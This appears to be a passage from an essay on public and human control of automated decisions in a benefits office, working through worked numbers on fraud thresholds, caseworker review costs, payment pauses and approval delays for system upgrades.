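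Henrik Skaug Sætra argues in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (2020) that even extensive government by AI could be legitimate if people controlled society's direction and fundamental goals and kept mechanisms for control and backup. Machines would work out how to achieve those goals.

Ends and means are hard to separate in the benefits office, though, because the program's threshold for stopping a claim is a choice of aims, even if it looks like a technical setting. Suppose that at one threshold the program stops 900 fraudulent claims and 100 honest ones, and at a lower threshold it stops 950 fraudulent claims and 300 honest ones. Whoever chooses the lower threshold has decided that stopping 50 more fraudulent claims is worth 200 more honest people losing their income.

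The example also suggests a partial answer to Danaher. Voters can discuss those four numbers without understanding how the program works, and an office could be required to get the legislature's approval before changing the threshold. Voters would still need to know who the honest people are, since they might feel differently if most of those people were disabled. And a claimant could not learn from the numbers why the program had picked her.

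### The price in speed and scale

All three parties can keep some agency while a program acts, but each kind has a drawback. Giving the caseworker real control of every decision is the most expensive option. At ten minutes a file, 1,000 flags a month would occupy about one full-time caseworker, and a national office with 100,000 flags would need about a hundred. The office also could act no faster than its caseworkers could read the files. If officials instead set the program's limits and inspect the pattern of decisions afterwards, the office can handle far more claims, but people like the 120 in hospital are harmed by whatever the officials failed to foresee.

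Giving claimants a pause before their benefit stops costs public money. Suppose the office keeps paying every flagged claimant for two weeks. Each month, the 900 fraudulent claimants receive 1,800 extra weeks of benefit. If 50 honest claimants use the time to clear themselves, the office pays fraudulent claimants 36 weeks of benefit for every honest person it protects from losing her income. Voters would disagree about whether that is a fair price.

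Public control slows down improvements. If an upgrade would reduce the number of wrongly stopped payments from 100 a month to 10, a three-month approval process means 270 more honest claimants lose their payments. But if the supplier has exaggerated and the upgrade is worse than the current system, the delay protects claimants.

Some automated actions happen too fast for a person to pause them. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives the example of trading programs that could destabilise a market before any trader can react. As with the plants Bainbridge describes that fail within seconds, people can control these programs only beforehand, by limiting how much they may trade or not letting them trade at all.
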